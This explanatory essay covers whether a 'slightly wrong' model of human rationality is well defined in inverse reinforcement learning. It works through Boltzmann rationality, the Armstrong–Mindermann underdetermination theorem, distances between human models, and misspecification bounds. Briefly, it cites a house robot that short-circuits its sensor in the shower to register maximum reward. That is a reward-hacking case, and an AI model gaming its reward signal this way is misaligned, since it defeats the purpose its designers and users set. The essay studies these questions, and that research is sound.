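# Whether a "slightly wrong" model of human rationality is well defined

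## What does a value learner assume about the person it learns from?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a score, and a system learns by trial and error to make that score as high as it can. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Most tasks have no such score. Nobody knows quite how to score a robot's scrambled eggs, for example, so the inverse method infers a score from how people scramble eggs.

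The technique is in commercial use. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey it alongside a branch of economics that estimates preferences from choices by similar methods. The largest published application they know of is for Google Maps. Researchers fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

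A route planner that infers travellers' preferences from their behaviour can be useful even if it gets those preferences wrong, as long as the routes are good. Stuart Russell, as Steinhardt and Evans note in an essay on the method's pitfalls, has proposed using the same method to teach AI systems human values. Such a system, called a value learner, has to get the preferences themselves right. To learn from behaviour, it needs some account of how wants turn into actions, and no available account is exactly true of people. Whether it even makes sense to hope that a nearly true account will yield nearly right values depends on what "nearly" means.

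### A paper left until the last day

Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works or relaxes. Working takes one unit of effort, and finishing brings her a reward that shrinks slightly with each day of delay. She relaxes until the last possible day, then writes the paper. An observer who knows how much effort the work takes has to estimate the size of the reward, which represents how much Alice cares about the paper.

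Suppose the observer assumes Alice is rational apart from random slips. A rational person would write the paper on the first day if she cared enough, since waiting only shrinks the reward, and otherwise would never write it. Every idle day is therefore evidence that Alice doesn't care enough. After six idle days, the observer concludes that the paper is very probably not worth the effort to her. When she then writes it, the only remaining explanation is that she acts very randomly, so the estimate returns to roughly where it began, and the observer has learned almost nothing in nine days about what she wants.

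A different observer allows for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people mark down future rewards steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives a simple version, in which a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1+*d*) of its full value. Offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow, such a person takes the $100, because tomorrow's $110 feels like $55. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, the same person prefers to wait for the $110, but switches to the $100 when day 30 comes. Someone like this can badly want to finish a paper and still find, every morning, that today's effort feels larger than the reward. An observer who allows for this never becomes confident that Alice does not care.

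So an observer will interpret the idle days as a preference (she would rather relax) or a mistake (she would rather have finished), depending on what the observer assumed beforehand. Real procrastination is just as hard to interpret. Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, followed students through a long-term task and found that those who discounted future rewards more also procrastinated more. This doesn't settle whether the delay was an error. Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, used the same data, in which psychology students had a 16-week semester to complete seven hours of research participation, and simulated several explanations. If the credit comes only at the end of the semester and students discount it at a steady rate, their best plan is to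 leave the work until late. If students discount future effort more steeply than future reward, the best plan in week 0 is to start in week 2, the best plan in week 2 is to start in week 4, and they keep postponing the start until the deadline. Both simulations produce late finishers. Some of the real students said they had been waiting for a study that interested them.

### Reward functions, planners and policies

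A few definitions make the difficulty exact. A *reward function* is a numerical statement of what an agent wants: it gives a value to each action in each situation. A *policy* is a full description of what the agent does, or how likely the agent is to do it, in every situation. Something has to connect the two, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call it a *planner*. A planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it holds all of the agent's rationality and biases. In short:

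planner(reward function) = policy

or, in symbols, *p*(*R*) = *π*. A pair of planner and reward function that together produce the observed policy is a *decomposition* of that policy. Alice's behaviour has at least two that look sensible: a noisy but otherwise rational planner with a modest reward for finishing, and a hyperbolic planner with a large one.

A learner's *human model* (some papers say "behavioural model") is the planner it assumes a person has. Skalse and Abate (2024) describe the learning problem in these terms in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. The person has a true reward function *R*\* and acts through a true planner *g*, so the learner observes the policy *g*(*R*\*). The learner assumes a planner *f* and looks for a reward function *R*ₕ that satisfies *f*(*R*ₕ) = *g*(*R*\*). *Misspecification* means that *f* and *g* differ.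 The learner cannot alter the observed policy and does not alter *f*, so it can accommodate a mismatch between its model and the person only by changing its estimate of what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner cannot work out both the planner and the reward from behaviour alone, because more than one pair always fits. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), most methods assume a model of the human, while a few try to learn one from data.

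### The usual human model

The assumption that most methods make is *Boltzmann rationality*: people choose better actions more often, with a fixed level of noise. In a situation *s*, the probability of an action *a* is proportional to

exp(*β* · *Q*(*s*, *a*))

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of the action, counting both its immediate reward and what the agent can expect to collect afterwards. The number *β* sets the level of noise. At *β* = 0 the person chooses at random, and as *β* grows the choices approach perfection. Take two actions whose values differ by 1. With *β* = 1 the person picks the better one about 73 percent of the time, and with *β* = 3 about 95 percent.

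Chatbot training uses the same formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers fit a reward function to the comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which developers assume that the probability of someone preferring one answer to another depends on the difference in reward multiplied by *β*, and usually treat *β* as a constant for all people and questions.

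Boltzmann rationality is false as a description of people because it treats their errors as random, when human errors are systematic. A Boltzmann-rational person is always more likely to choose a better action than a worse one, so if they face the same choice often enough, they will pick the best option most often. Horter and colleagues cite the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman's problem about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Asked whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, most people choose the second, which cannot be more probable than the first. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality must conclude that people value the majority's answer more, and further answers of the same kind only strengthen that conclusion.

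People also make systematic errors in choices over time. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) tested 13,629 people in 61 countries and found consistent rates of several known anomalies. In one anomaly, a person prefers $500 now to $550 in a year, but prefers $5,500 in a year to $5,000 now, even though the delayed amount is 10% larger in both cases. Random errors would not push choices in the same direction across so many countries.

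The Boltzmann formula does not describe even a person with limited reasoning ability very well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need a perfect estimate of the value of every action, because those values determine how often the person makes each mistake. Someone who makes mistakes because the problem is too hard to work out does not have such estimates.

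*Supervised Reward Inference* reports that assuming people's errors are only noise recovers the correct set of best policies only for people who take the best actions most frequently. Alice doesn't meet this condition if she does want to finish early, because she takes the worse action on every day but the last. Evans and colleagues built a case where the assumption changes what the learner infers. An agent walks past several restaurants on three occasions, eating at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A learner that allows only for noise infers a preference for doughnuts, but one whose model includes temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café.

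Horter and colleagues keep the formula but try to correct it. They use a language model to estimate how likely each human comparison is to reflect a cognitive bias, and they lower *β* for the suspect ones. In their tests, this made the trained model less prone to favour biased answers. However, their *β* stays between 0 and 1, so the method treats bias as extra noise. A comparison that looks biased counts for less, but it never counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

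### What unlimited data would leave open

A thought experiment by Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of training AI from human feedback, suggests that these problems would not fade as data accumulate. The learner has unlimited computing power and the complete human policy, a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Its task is to produce any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes every practical obstacle, but he still considers it wide open.

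The table already contains all of Alice's behaviour, so a perfectly accurate model of her only allows a machine to imitate her. To do better than Alice, for example by helping her start on the first day, the machine needs to know which parts of her policy to keep and which to discard as errors. A model of her mistakes supplies that information, but we cannot use accuracy to distinguish a good model of mistakes from a bad one, because every decomposition of the table predicts the table perfectly. Asking Alice does not solve this problem, because her answers are in the table too. The learner must still decide whether "I wish I had started earlier" reports a want or is merely something people say after a late night. To decide, it needs a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as a want or a mistake that behaviour alone cannot establish.

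Christiano grants that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains, where people behave nearly rationally. Driving from one place to another is such a domain, which fits the success with Google Maps, but designing a city or running a company probably is not. Christiano also thinks progress in cognitive science is much more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

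### Two meanings of "slightly wrong"

If no model of a human is perfect, the practical question is how accurate a model has to be. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, ask whether a roughly accurate model is enough or whether it must be highly accurate. The words "roughly" and "highly" suggest a scale, which requires a way to measure how far a model is from the truth.

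In mathematics, a *distance*, or *metric*, is a rule that gives a non-negative number to each pair of objects. The number is zero when an object is compared with itself and positive otherwise. It is the same in both directions, and going through a third object never makes the total shorter (the triangle inequality). A *pseudometric* meets the same conditions, except that it may give zero to two different objects. Difference in height is a pseudometric on people, since two people of equal height are at distance zero. Doubling every number in a reward function changes none of the agent's preferences, so a pseudometric that puts the original and the doubled version at distance zero might well be useful for comparing reward functions.

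People who call a human model "slightly wrong" tend to have one of two distances in mind, although the phrase seems to refer to a third, the distance between the assumed planner and the true one.

One way to define "slightly wrong" is by behaviour. The assumed planner is slightly wrong if, given the same wants, it predicts nearly the same actions as the true planner. This definition compares policies, and an observer can check the match against what people do.

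The other is values. The assumed planner is slightly wrong if a learner that relies on it infers nearly the right reward function. This compares *R*ₕ with *R*\*, which no observer ever sees.

A model can predict a person's behavior well and still be wrong about what they want. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, describe two people who each have thirty days to pay a parking fine. The hassle of paying varies from day to day. The first person weighs present and future consistently. The second gives everything in the future only 80 percent of its weight relative to today, and faces a somewhat different spread of hassles. Their chances of paying on any given day, if they have not already paid, differ by less than half a percentage point. Either description would therefore give nearly the same predictions of when a person pays, but only the second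 person is putting off something they would, on reflection, rather get done.

Selecting models by how well they predict behaviour may even favour the wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that this person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. The true theory could predict all 100, but a small error about how the work leads to the goal could make it wrong on two or three days, and so less accurate than the false theory. Conversely, a crude model that predicts delay but gets the number of days wrong may predict Alice's behaviour badly and still lead to roughly the right conclusion about her wish to finish.

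A value learner can test its predictions of a person's behaviour, but its purpose is to learn their values. The hope behind "slightly wrong" is that a model that is close to right about behaviour will lead the learner to nearly the right values. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether some function of the error in the human model bounds the error in the inferred reward. If so, better models of human behaviour would tighten the guarantee on the inferred reward. If small errors in the model can instead produce catastrophic errors in the reward, they write, the whole framework of reward learning "seems ill-fated", because nobody will ever have a perfect human model.

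## Why might there be no natural distance between two models of a person?

A guarantee of that kind would need a numerical measure of the error in the human model. The best reason to doubt that a natural measure exists comes from a theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann proved in two lines. The theorem is about how many explanations fit a person's behaviour, so applying it to distance requires a further inference, which is weaker than it looks.

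### Any want fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann start where Christiano's thought experiment does, with a learner that already has the person's complete policy *π*. All that remains is to split *π* into a planner and a reward function. Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

- For every policy *π* and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = *π*.
- For every planner *p* and every policy *π* that *p* can produce, there is a reward function *R* such that *p*(*R*) = *π*.

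To prove the first part, let *p* be the planner that returns *π* for every reward function, including *R*. The second part is true by definition, since "*p* can produce *π*" means that *p* returns *π* for some reward function.

The first part means that behaviour alone never rules out a reward function. Whether we suppose Alice wants to finish her paper or destroy it, some planner turns that goal into exactly what she did over the nine days. The second part means that if a learner has already settled on a planner, and that planner can produce the observed behaviour at all, the learner will find a reward function that fits perfectly, however wrong the planner is.

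Researchers already knew of a milder ambiguity, in which several reward functions explain the same behaviour even if people choose as well as they can. Rawat and Rust find this problem in both economics and machine learning. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as whether every reward is doubled, and a learner can resolve much of the rest by watching a rational agent in enough different environments. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that ambiguity about how irrational the agent is may remain however many environments the learner observes. They see this as a case of David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be.

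Knowing how an agent works inside does not obviously help. Stuart Armstrong's 2017 essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a machine whose whole program is to press one button until an outsider presses a control marked X, and then to press a different button. The same program fits three interpretations of X. It could be coercive brain surgery on a machine that wants to press the first button, a release from tiresome social obligations for a machine that always wanted to press the second, or a switch that changes which button the machine enjoys pressing. Armstrong allows that we might learn more from the wiring of a human brain than from behaviour, but only with extra assumptions.

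### Three decompositions that fit everyone

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three decompositions that they call degenerate, each of which fits any policy. The first pairs a reward of zero for everything with an *indifferent planner*, *p*_π, which returns the policy *π* for every reward function. On this account, Alice wants nothing, and she would have relaxed for eight days and written on the ninth no matter what she had wanted.

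Another decomposition makes Alice perfectly rational. The *greedy planner*, *p*_g, always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function *R*_π gives 1 to whatever Alice does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Under this decomposition, she wanted to do exactly what she did, including delaying. A model that treats all behaviour as rational can be badly wrong. Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, imagines someone who declares at gunpoint that they are perfectly happy. Such a model implies that they like being threatened.

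The remaining decomposition negates both the planner and the reward function of the rational one. The *anti-greedy planner*, −*p*_g, always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and −*R*_π gives −1 to whatever Alice does and 0 to everything else. Together they predict the same behavior as the rational decomposition, but imply that Alice hates everything she does.

The same trick works on any decomposition. For a planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that does with each reward function what *p* would do with its opposite, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

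−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*

and whenever (*p*, *R*) fits a person's behaviour, (−*p*, −*R*) fits it equally well. If Alice could be a procrastinator who badly wants to finish, she could also be someone who badly wants not to finish and is bad at avoiding it in exactly the matching way.

Modelling a person as rational with reward *R* or as anti-rational with reward −*R* makes no difference to prediction, but it matters for value learning. A reader of Armstrong's essay *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* imagined a chess program that looks for the move with the highest score. If the scores are negated, and the program looks for the lowest score on a computer that stores plus and minus signs the other way round, the same wires carry the same signals as before. For prediction, then, "rational" and "anti-rational" describe only our account of the machine. But a value learner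 takes the reward function from the person and pursues it with its own competent planner. A machine that has learned *R* from a shopkeeper will help the shop make money, while one that has learned −*R* will try to bankrupt it.

Discarding the degenerate decompositions, which nobody believes, would still leave more than one answer. *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise*, another of Armstrong's essays, uses the example of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull on people's estimates. In a simplified version, a person would pay about $25 for a keyboard, with some random variation. If they are first asked for the last two digits of their social security number, *s*, they offer on average three quarters of $25 plus a quarter of *s*. With *s* = 80, that comes to $38.75. They may value the keyboard at $25 and have an anchoring bias, or they may have no bias and actually value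 a keyboard more after thinking of a large number. Both accounts predict every offer equally well.

The data still rule out a fixed value of $25 with only random error, because the average offer over many people would be about $31.25. But behaviour can rule out a reward function only in combination with particular planners, so some planner always remains under which that reward function fits.

### How much could go wrong?

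Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on the possible damage from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied machines with faulty reward signals. One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. The *regret* of a policy is how much less reward it collects than the best policy would have collected. Suppose a machine has to act without knowing which reward function is the right one. Whatever policy *π* it follows,

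max over *R* of Regret(*π*, *R*) ≥ ½ · max over *π*′ and *R* of Regret(*π*′, *R*)

For any policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum over all policies and reward functions.

The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the reverse of *R* is 1 − *R*. A policy's total rewards under *R* and 1 − *R* add up to the number of steps, so it cannot do well under both. Take a machine that serves someone tea or coffee for ten days, earning 1 each day for the drink they want and 0 for the other. If it always serves tea, its regret is 0 for a tea lover and 10 for a coffee lover. If it alternates, its regret is 5 for either. It cannot guarantee less than 5, half the worst possible regret. Alexander Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the same case with two states in place of two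 drinks, and generalises it to any rich enough set of candidate reward functions.

This is a worst case for a learner that has ruled out nothing, and little follows from it about a learner with even modest background knowledge. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, since the observed reward has no real connection to the true one if every kind of corruption is possible. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper made a similar complaint, writing that the planner plays the same role as the corruption, so adapting the theorem took little work. The reviewer considered the paper's real novelty to be its argument that a preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem.

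### Tea or coffee

A small example puts numbers on all this. Someone chooses between tea and coffee every morning. Let *d* be how much more they want tea than coffee, so that a negative *d* means they prefer coffee, and suppose that

log-odds of choosing tea = *βd* + *b*

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance of tea divided by the chance of coffee. It is 0 when the two are equally likely and positive when tea is more likely. *β* measures how strongly the person's choices respond to their wants, and *b* is habit, a tendency to choose tea that is independent of wanting it. With *b* = 0 and a positive *β*, this is Boltzmann rationality for two options.

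The person chooses tea on 73 percent of mornings, which is a log-odds of 1. Each of these human models fits exactly:

| Responsiveness *β* | Habit *b* | Inferred *d* | What the person is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Wants tea and usually picks it |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | Wants coffee and usually picks tea |
| 0 | 1 | Any value | Drinks tea from habit, whatever they want |

The top two rows are a pair (*p*, *R*) and its negation (−*p*, −*R*), and the bottom row is an indifferent planner. Even within the top row, the meaning of the coffee mornings is unclear. Machine learning researchers usually read them as mistakes. Rawat and Rust explain that economists get the same formula by assuming that people always choose what is best for them at that moment, for reasons the observer cannot fully see. On that reading, the person actually wanted coffee on 27 percent of mornings.

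An experiment would narrow the possibilities only if we also assumed something about what the person wants. Suppose the café takes a dollar off the price of tea and the log-odds rises from 1 to 2. If we assume that the person likes saving money, *β* must be positive, and it equals 1 when we measure wants in dollars. Without that assumption, they might dislike both saving money and tea, and have a *β* of −1. Even with *β* = 1, we know only that *d* + *b* = 1. The person may prefer tea by a dollar's worth and have no habit, or prefer coffee by a dollar's worth and have a habit of 2.

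### From many explanations to no distance

One might argue that there is no natural distance between models of a person because behaviour is our only evidence about that person. The three models in the table predict the same behaviour, so there is no distance between them on this evidence. Yet one implies that the person wants tea, another that they want coffee, and the last leaves the matter open. If models this different are equally close to the truth, calling a model "slightly wrong" is meaningless.

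Three claims are easy to confuse: that no distance between models of a person exists, that many exist but none is privileged, and that no distance based on behaviour keeps the error in the inferred values small without further assumptions.

It is possible to define a distance between planners. A rule that gives 0 to identical planners and 1 to any two different ones is a metric, but a useless one, because it makes every wrong model equally wrong. A better rule compares what two planners do with the same reward function. The argument above instead compares decompositions, which pair each planner with whatever reward function makes it fit, so their predictions must match.

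Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what it means for two human models to be "close", and they explore the answer that the two always produce similar policies. To turn this into a distance, choose a distance *d*_Π between policies and take the largest gap over all reward functions:

*D*(*f*, *g*) = max over *R* of *d*_Π(*f*(*R*), *g*(*R*))

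If there is no largest gap, the distance is the value that the gaps approach. The distance from *f* to *g* is the same as the distance from *g* to *f*. It also obeys the triangle inequality, because for any reward function the gap between *f* and *h* is at most the gap between *f* and *g* plus the gap between *g* and *h*.

This distance easily separates the models in the table. Give the top two a person who wants tea with *d* = 1, and one predicts tea on 73 percent of mornings and the other on 27 percent. With *d* = 5 the predictions are over 99 percent and under 1 percent, and as *d* grows the gap approaches 100 percentage points, the most there could be. The habitual tea drinker is up to 73 points from each of them. (An indifferent planner is a special case. It ignores the reward function, so it is its own negative, at distance zero.)

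The argument is right about measurement. We can calculate the largest gap between two planners we have written down, but not between a written planner and a person. People act on the wants they have, so observing a person shows what their planner does with only one reward function, and we don't know which one. If someone drinks tea on 73 percent of mornings, a learner that assumes *β* = 1 and *b* = 0 may be exactly right or almost 100 percentage points off, and we can't find out which by observing more mornings.

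### What researchers have concluded

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem proves that behaviour underdetermines the planner and the reward function. The theorem does not mention distance, and the paper's main text uses the word only for gaps between complexity scores. Armstrong's strongest wording, in the essay *Normative assumptions: regret*, is that human behaviour cannot establish the reward function or the planner "in any meaningful way whatsoever", which is still a claim about what the evidence can establish. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* lists further results that Armstrong draws from the paper, including that no simple definition separates a bias from a preference unless it connects with human judgement. None of these results concerns distance, and Armstrong adds that a few assumptions will probably be enough.

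*Supervised Reward Inference* also cites the theorem for the point that reward inference is underdetermined unless the learner assumes a correct planner. Other researchers write as if a model could be more or less wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) refers to a "slightly misspecified model of rationality", and *Future directions for ambitious value learning* raises the hope that the outcome will be good if the model of human mistakes is "not too misspecified". Skalse and Abate warn that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward, but this warning also requires some scale on which misspecification is mild. None of these works concludes that no distance exists.

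### Is one distance better than the rest?

The claim that no distance is privileged has more support. The largest gap depends on which reward functions we include. If *d* can be any number, the largest gap between a person whose responsiveness is 0.1 and one whose responsiveness is −0.1, neither with any habit, again approaches 100 points. If each drink's reward must lie between −1 and 1, the range that Armstrong and Mindermann use, then *d* lies between −2 and 2 and the largest gap is 10 points.

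The distance between two models also depends on how we compare policies. Suppose the learner assumes *β* = 1 and *b* = 0, but the person either has a small habit, *b* = 0.1, or is slightly more responsive, *β* = 1.1. Measured in percentage points, missing the habit is the larger error, with a gap of at most 2.5 points against 2.1. In log-odds the order reverses, because the habit produces a gap of 0.1 whatever *d* is, while the gap from responsiveness grows without limit as *d* does. If the learner is choosing which drink to serve, only the habit can lead it to the wrong one, because a 10 percent error in responsiveness never turns a preference for tea into a preference for coffee.

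Everitt and colleagues faced a similar choice about how to limit errors in rewards. They considered assuming that the observed reward never differs from the true one by more than a small amount *ε*, but rejected this because all their examples violate it. In one example, a robot in the shower observes the maximum reward when the true reward is tiny. They instead limited the number of situations in which the observed reward can be wrong. A reward signal that is completely wrong in just one situation is far from the true reward if distance is measured by the largest error, but close to it if distance is measured by the number of errors.

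Skalse and Abate list several distances between policies. One is the Euclidean distance between the probabilities of each action in each situation. Another compares how often the agent ends up in each situation and takes each action there. Two drivers who differ only in what they would do if a bridge collapsed in front of them are some way apart on the Euclidean measure and almost identical on the other. Skalse and Abate remark that Euclidean distance captures the relevant kind of similarity between policies. That is evidence against treating all distances as equally good, but it applies only to comparing two policies. To compare two models of a person, someone still has to decide which reward functions to include and whether to take the largest gap or an average.

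Armstrong's *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* argues that people can judge each other's wants and mistakes because they share assumptions, but that those assumptions are a series of evolutionary kludges that do not "carve reality at its joints". This is a reason to expect no natural distance, since one that counted some mistakes about people as large and others as small would presumably be just as untidy. One reader replied that a crude model would at least produce values correlated with the true ones, and suggested measuring how effective people are by ranking all their possible actions by utility and seeing how high their actual choices come. Armstrong expected the values from such a model to be meaningless, and neither offered a test. The reader's measure also requires knowing the utilities, which are what the learner is trying to find.

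### Close models, opposite wants

A distance between two planners can be useful without being more natural than the alternatives, as long as a small distance guarantees a small error in the inferred values. Defining the distance as the worst error in values that results from mistaking one planner for the other would give this guarantee, but nobody could check that the distance is small without already knowing the values. The question is whether a distance based on behaviour can give the same guarantee.

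Suppose the person now chooses tea on 52 percent of mornings, a log-odds of 0.08. With *β* = 1 and *b* = 0, the learner infers *d* = 0.08, a slight preference for tea. With *β* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, it infers *d* = −0.02, a slight preference for coffee. For any given *d*, the two models' predicted probabilities of choosing tea differ by at most 2.5 percentage points, but here they lead the learner to serve different drinks.

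How much this matters depends on the responsiveness. If *d* is in dollars and *β* = 1, tea is worth eight cents more than coffee to the person if there is no habit, and two cents less if *b* = 0.1, so serving the wrong drink costs them pennies. With *β* = 0.01, the same 52 percent implies that tea is worth $8 more than coffee if there is no habit, and $2 less if *b* = 0.1. The two models are still never more than 2.5 points apart. In general the error in *d* is *b* divided by *β*, so a small enough *β* makes the error as large as we like without moving the models any further apart. Skalse and Abate prove a much more general result of this kind for any continuous human model.

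We can limit the error in the tea example by adding one more assumption. If the person's responsiveness is at least 0.5, an unnoticed habit of 0.1 can distort the inferred *d* by at most 20 cents. But this means assuming that people's wants move their choices in the right direction and with at least a certain strength, which no record of what they drink can establish.

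## If two models predict nearly the same behaviour, do they imply nearly the same values?

The tea drinker is a toy example, so it doesn't settle whether nearly accurate models can be this wrong about what people want in general. Researchers have proved theorems that support both answers, and much of the disagreement comes from different ways of measuring the distance between two models.

### Accurate predictions, wrong values

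Steinhardt and Evans argue informally that models can predict nearly the same behaviour but imply different values. A learning algorithm adjusts its model until the model predicts the observed actions well. Nobody observes the values, so the algorithm can compensate for an error elsewhere in the model by inferring the wrong values, whenever that improves the predictions. Suppose someone walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm whose model assumes people know the opening hours may infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password, an algorithm whose model doesn't include forgetting may infer that they intend to reset it again and again.

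Long-term plans make this worse. A person might spend 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. If every theory allows a 1 percent chance of a slip each day, and the theory with the right goal mispredicts one more day than the theory that the person enjoys boring tasks, the evidence favours the enjoyment theory by 99 to 1.

Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to reply that a theory with the right goal would also predict the details better, such as which chapters a student reads before an exam, and would eventually be preferred. But they cite a precedent against it. Linguists describe sentences as trees of nested phrases, yet programs that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than programs built around trees, perhaps because the nesting rarely affects which word comes next. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most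 closely tied to the reward, though identifying them already requires some knowledge of the reward.

More varied data would settle some of these cases. For example, someone who only wants the goal will take a short cut to it if one appears. Bob, a smoker in another example, is a harder case. He would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in a wide range of hypothetical situations but may still be false.

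### Two distances between a model and a person

Examples like these cannot establish how large the error in the values will be, so Hong and colleagues look for a bound on it. In their set-up, the reward function has a known form and some unknown parameters *θ*, such as the position of the pad on which a pilot wants to land. The learner picks the *θ* that makes the observed actions most probable under its human model (maximum likelihood). The error is the squared distance between this estimate and *θ*\*, the value the learner would have picked from the same data with the right human model. This is a debatable measure of how wrong a reward function is. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one value of *θ* fits best under the right model, which sets aside the ambiguity that remains even when the human model is correct.

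To compare the model with the person, they use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For each action, take the logarithm of the person's real probability of choosing it divided by the probability that the model predicts. Then average over the actions, counting each as often as the person really chooses it:

KL(person, model) = sum over *a* of *p*(*a*) · ln(*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*))

Here *p* is the person's probability and *q* is the model's. If someone drinks tea on 73 percent of mornings and the model predicts 50 percent, the divergence is 0.11. The divergence is zero only when *p* and *q* are equal.

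KL divergence is not a metric, because it is asymmetric and breaks the triangle inequality. If the model gives coffee a 1 percent chance and the person never drinks it, the divergence is 0.01, but if the person drinks coffee 1 percent of the time and the model gives it no chance, the divergence is infinite. Hong and colleagues call their measures distances only in a loose sense.

They define two of them:

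- The *worst-case distance* is the largest KL divergence between person and model over all values of *θ* and all situations.
- The *weighted distance* is the average KL divergence over the situations the person actually reaches, at the true value *θ*\* only.

The worst-case distance is defined in the same way as the largest-gap distance *D*(*f*, *g*), but uses KL divergence to compare policies. It is never smaller than the weighted distance, so a model that is close in the worst case is also close on average. Hong and colleagues therefore use the worst-case distance for their negative result and the weighted distance for their positive one, which makes both results as strong as possible.

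### A person who differs only where the learner looks

The negative result, their Theorem 2, applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any human model, any set of observed actions and any positive number *ε*, however small, some possible person is within a worst-case distance *ε* of the model but has a true *θ* far from the one the learner infers. The observed actions are also that person's most likely ones.

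Hong and colleagues state that the squared error exceeds half the largest possible squared distance between two values of *θ*, but their construction guarantees only about a quarter. If *θ* runs from 0 to 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the true value is at most 0.5 away, so the squared error is at most 0.25. The theorem's main point still holds, because the error does not shrink as *ε* shrinks.

The construction starts with a person who behaves exactly as the model predicts. It then changes this person's behaviour only at the true value of *θ*, by adding a strong attraction to tiny intervals around the actions the learner observed.

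Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a single choice of a number *a* between 0 and 1. We can picture it as the setting of a thermostat dial. The reward for a setting is

*r*(*a*) = *a*^*θ* · (1 − *a*)^(1 − *θ*)

so a person with *θ* near 0 wants the house cold and a person with *θ* near 1 wants it warm. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality and observes one setting, say 0.99. Under its model, this setting is about 2.7 times as likely from someone who likes warmth as from someone who likes cold, so the learner infers a *θ* near 1.

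Suppose real people match the model with one exception. Those who like the cold most, with *θ* below 0.001, are a billion times more attracted than the model predicts to a band of settings around 0.99 that is a trillionth of the dial wide. Even these people choose a setting inside the band only about 6 times in 10,000, and their KL divergence from the model is about 0.01. A narrower band would make the divergence smaller still. But a setting of 0.99 is hundreds of millions of times more likely from someone who loves the cold than from anyone else, so a learner that sees this setting and relies on the model gets the person's wants almost exactly backwards.

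KL divergence averages over everything the person might do, so a quirk that rarely appears adds little to it. But the learner infers values only from what the person actually did, which here was a result of the quirk.

Hong and colleagues consider the construction too contrived to matter much in practice. It works by choosing the person after seeing the data. For a person fixed in advance, data this misleading would be extremely rare. If the learner observed ten settings, all ten would have to fall inside such bands, and if the bands together contain one choice in a thousand, the odds against that are 10³⁰ to 1. Given thousands of settings from the same cold-lover, the learner would see almost only the ordinary pattern for someone who likes the cold and would infer a *θ* close to 0. Still, a learner that knows only that its model is within *ε* of the truth cannot rule this person out without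 assuming either that the data are typical or that people do not have quirks of this kind.

### When a small error stays small

Theorem 3 supplies assumptions under which the error is bounded. If the person and the model are both *strongly log-concave* in *θ* with constant *c*, then on average over the data the person might produce,

expected squared error ≤ (2 / *c*) · weighted distance

Under strong log-concavity, if the logarithm of any action's probability is plotted against *θ*, the curve bends downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least *c*. It can therefore have only one peak and no flat stretches.

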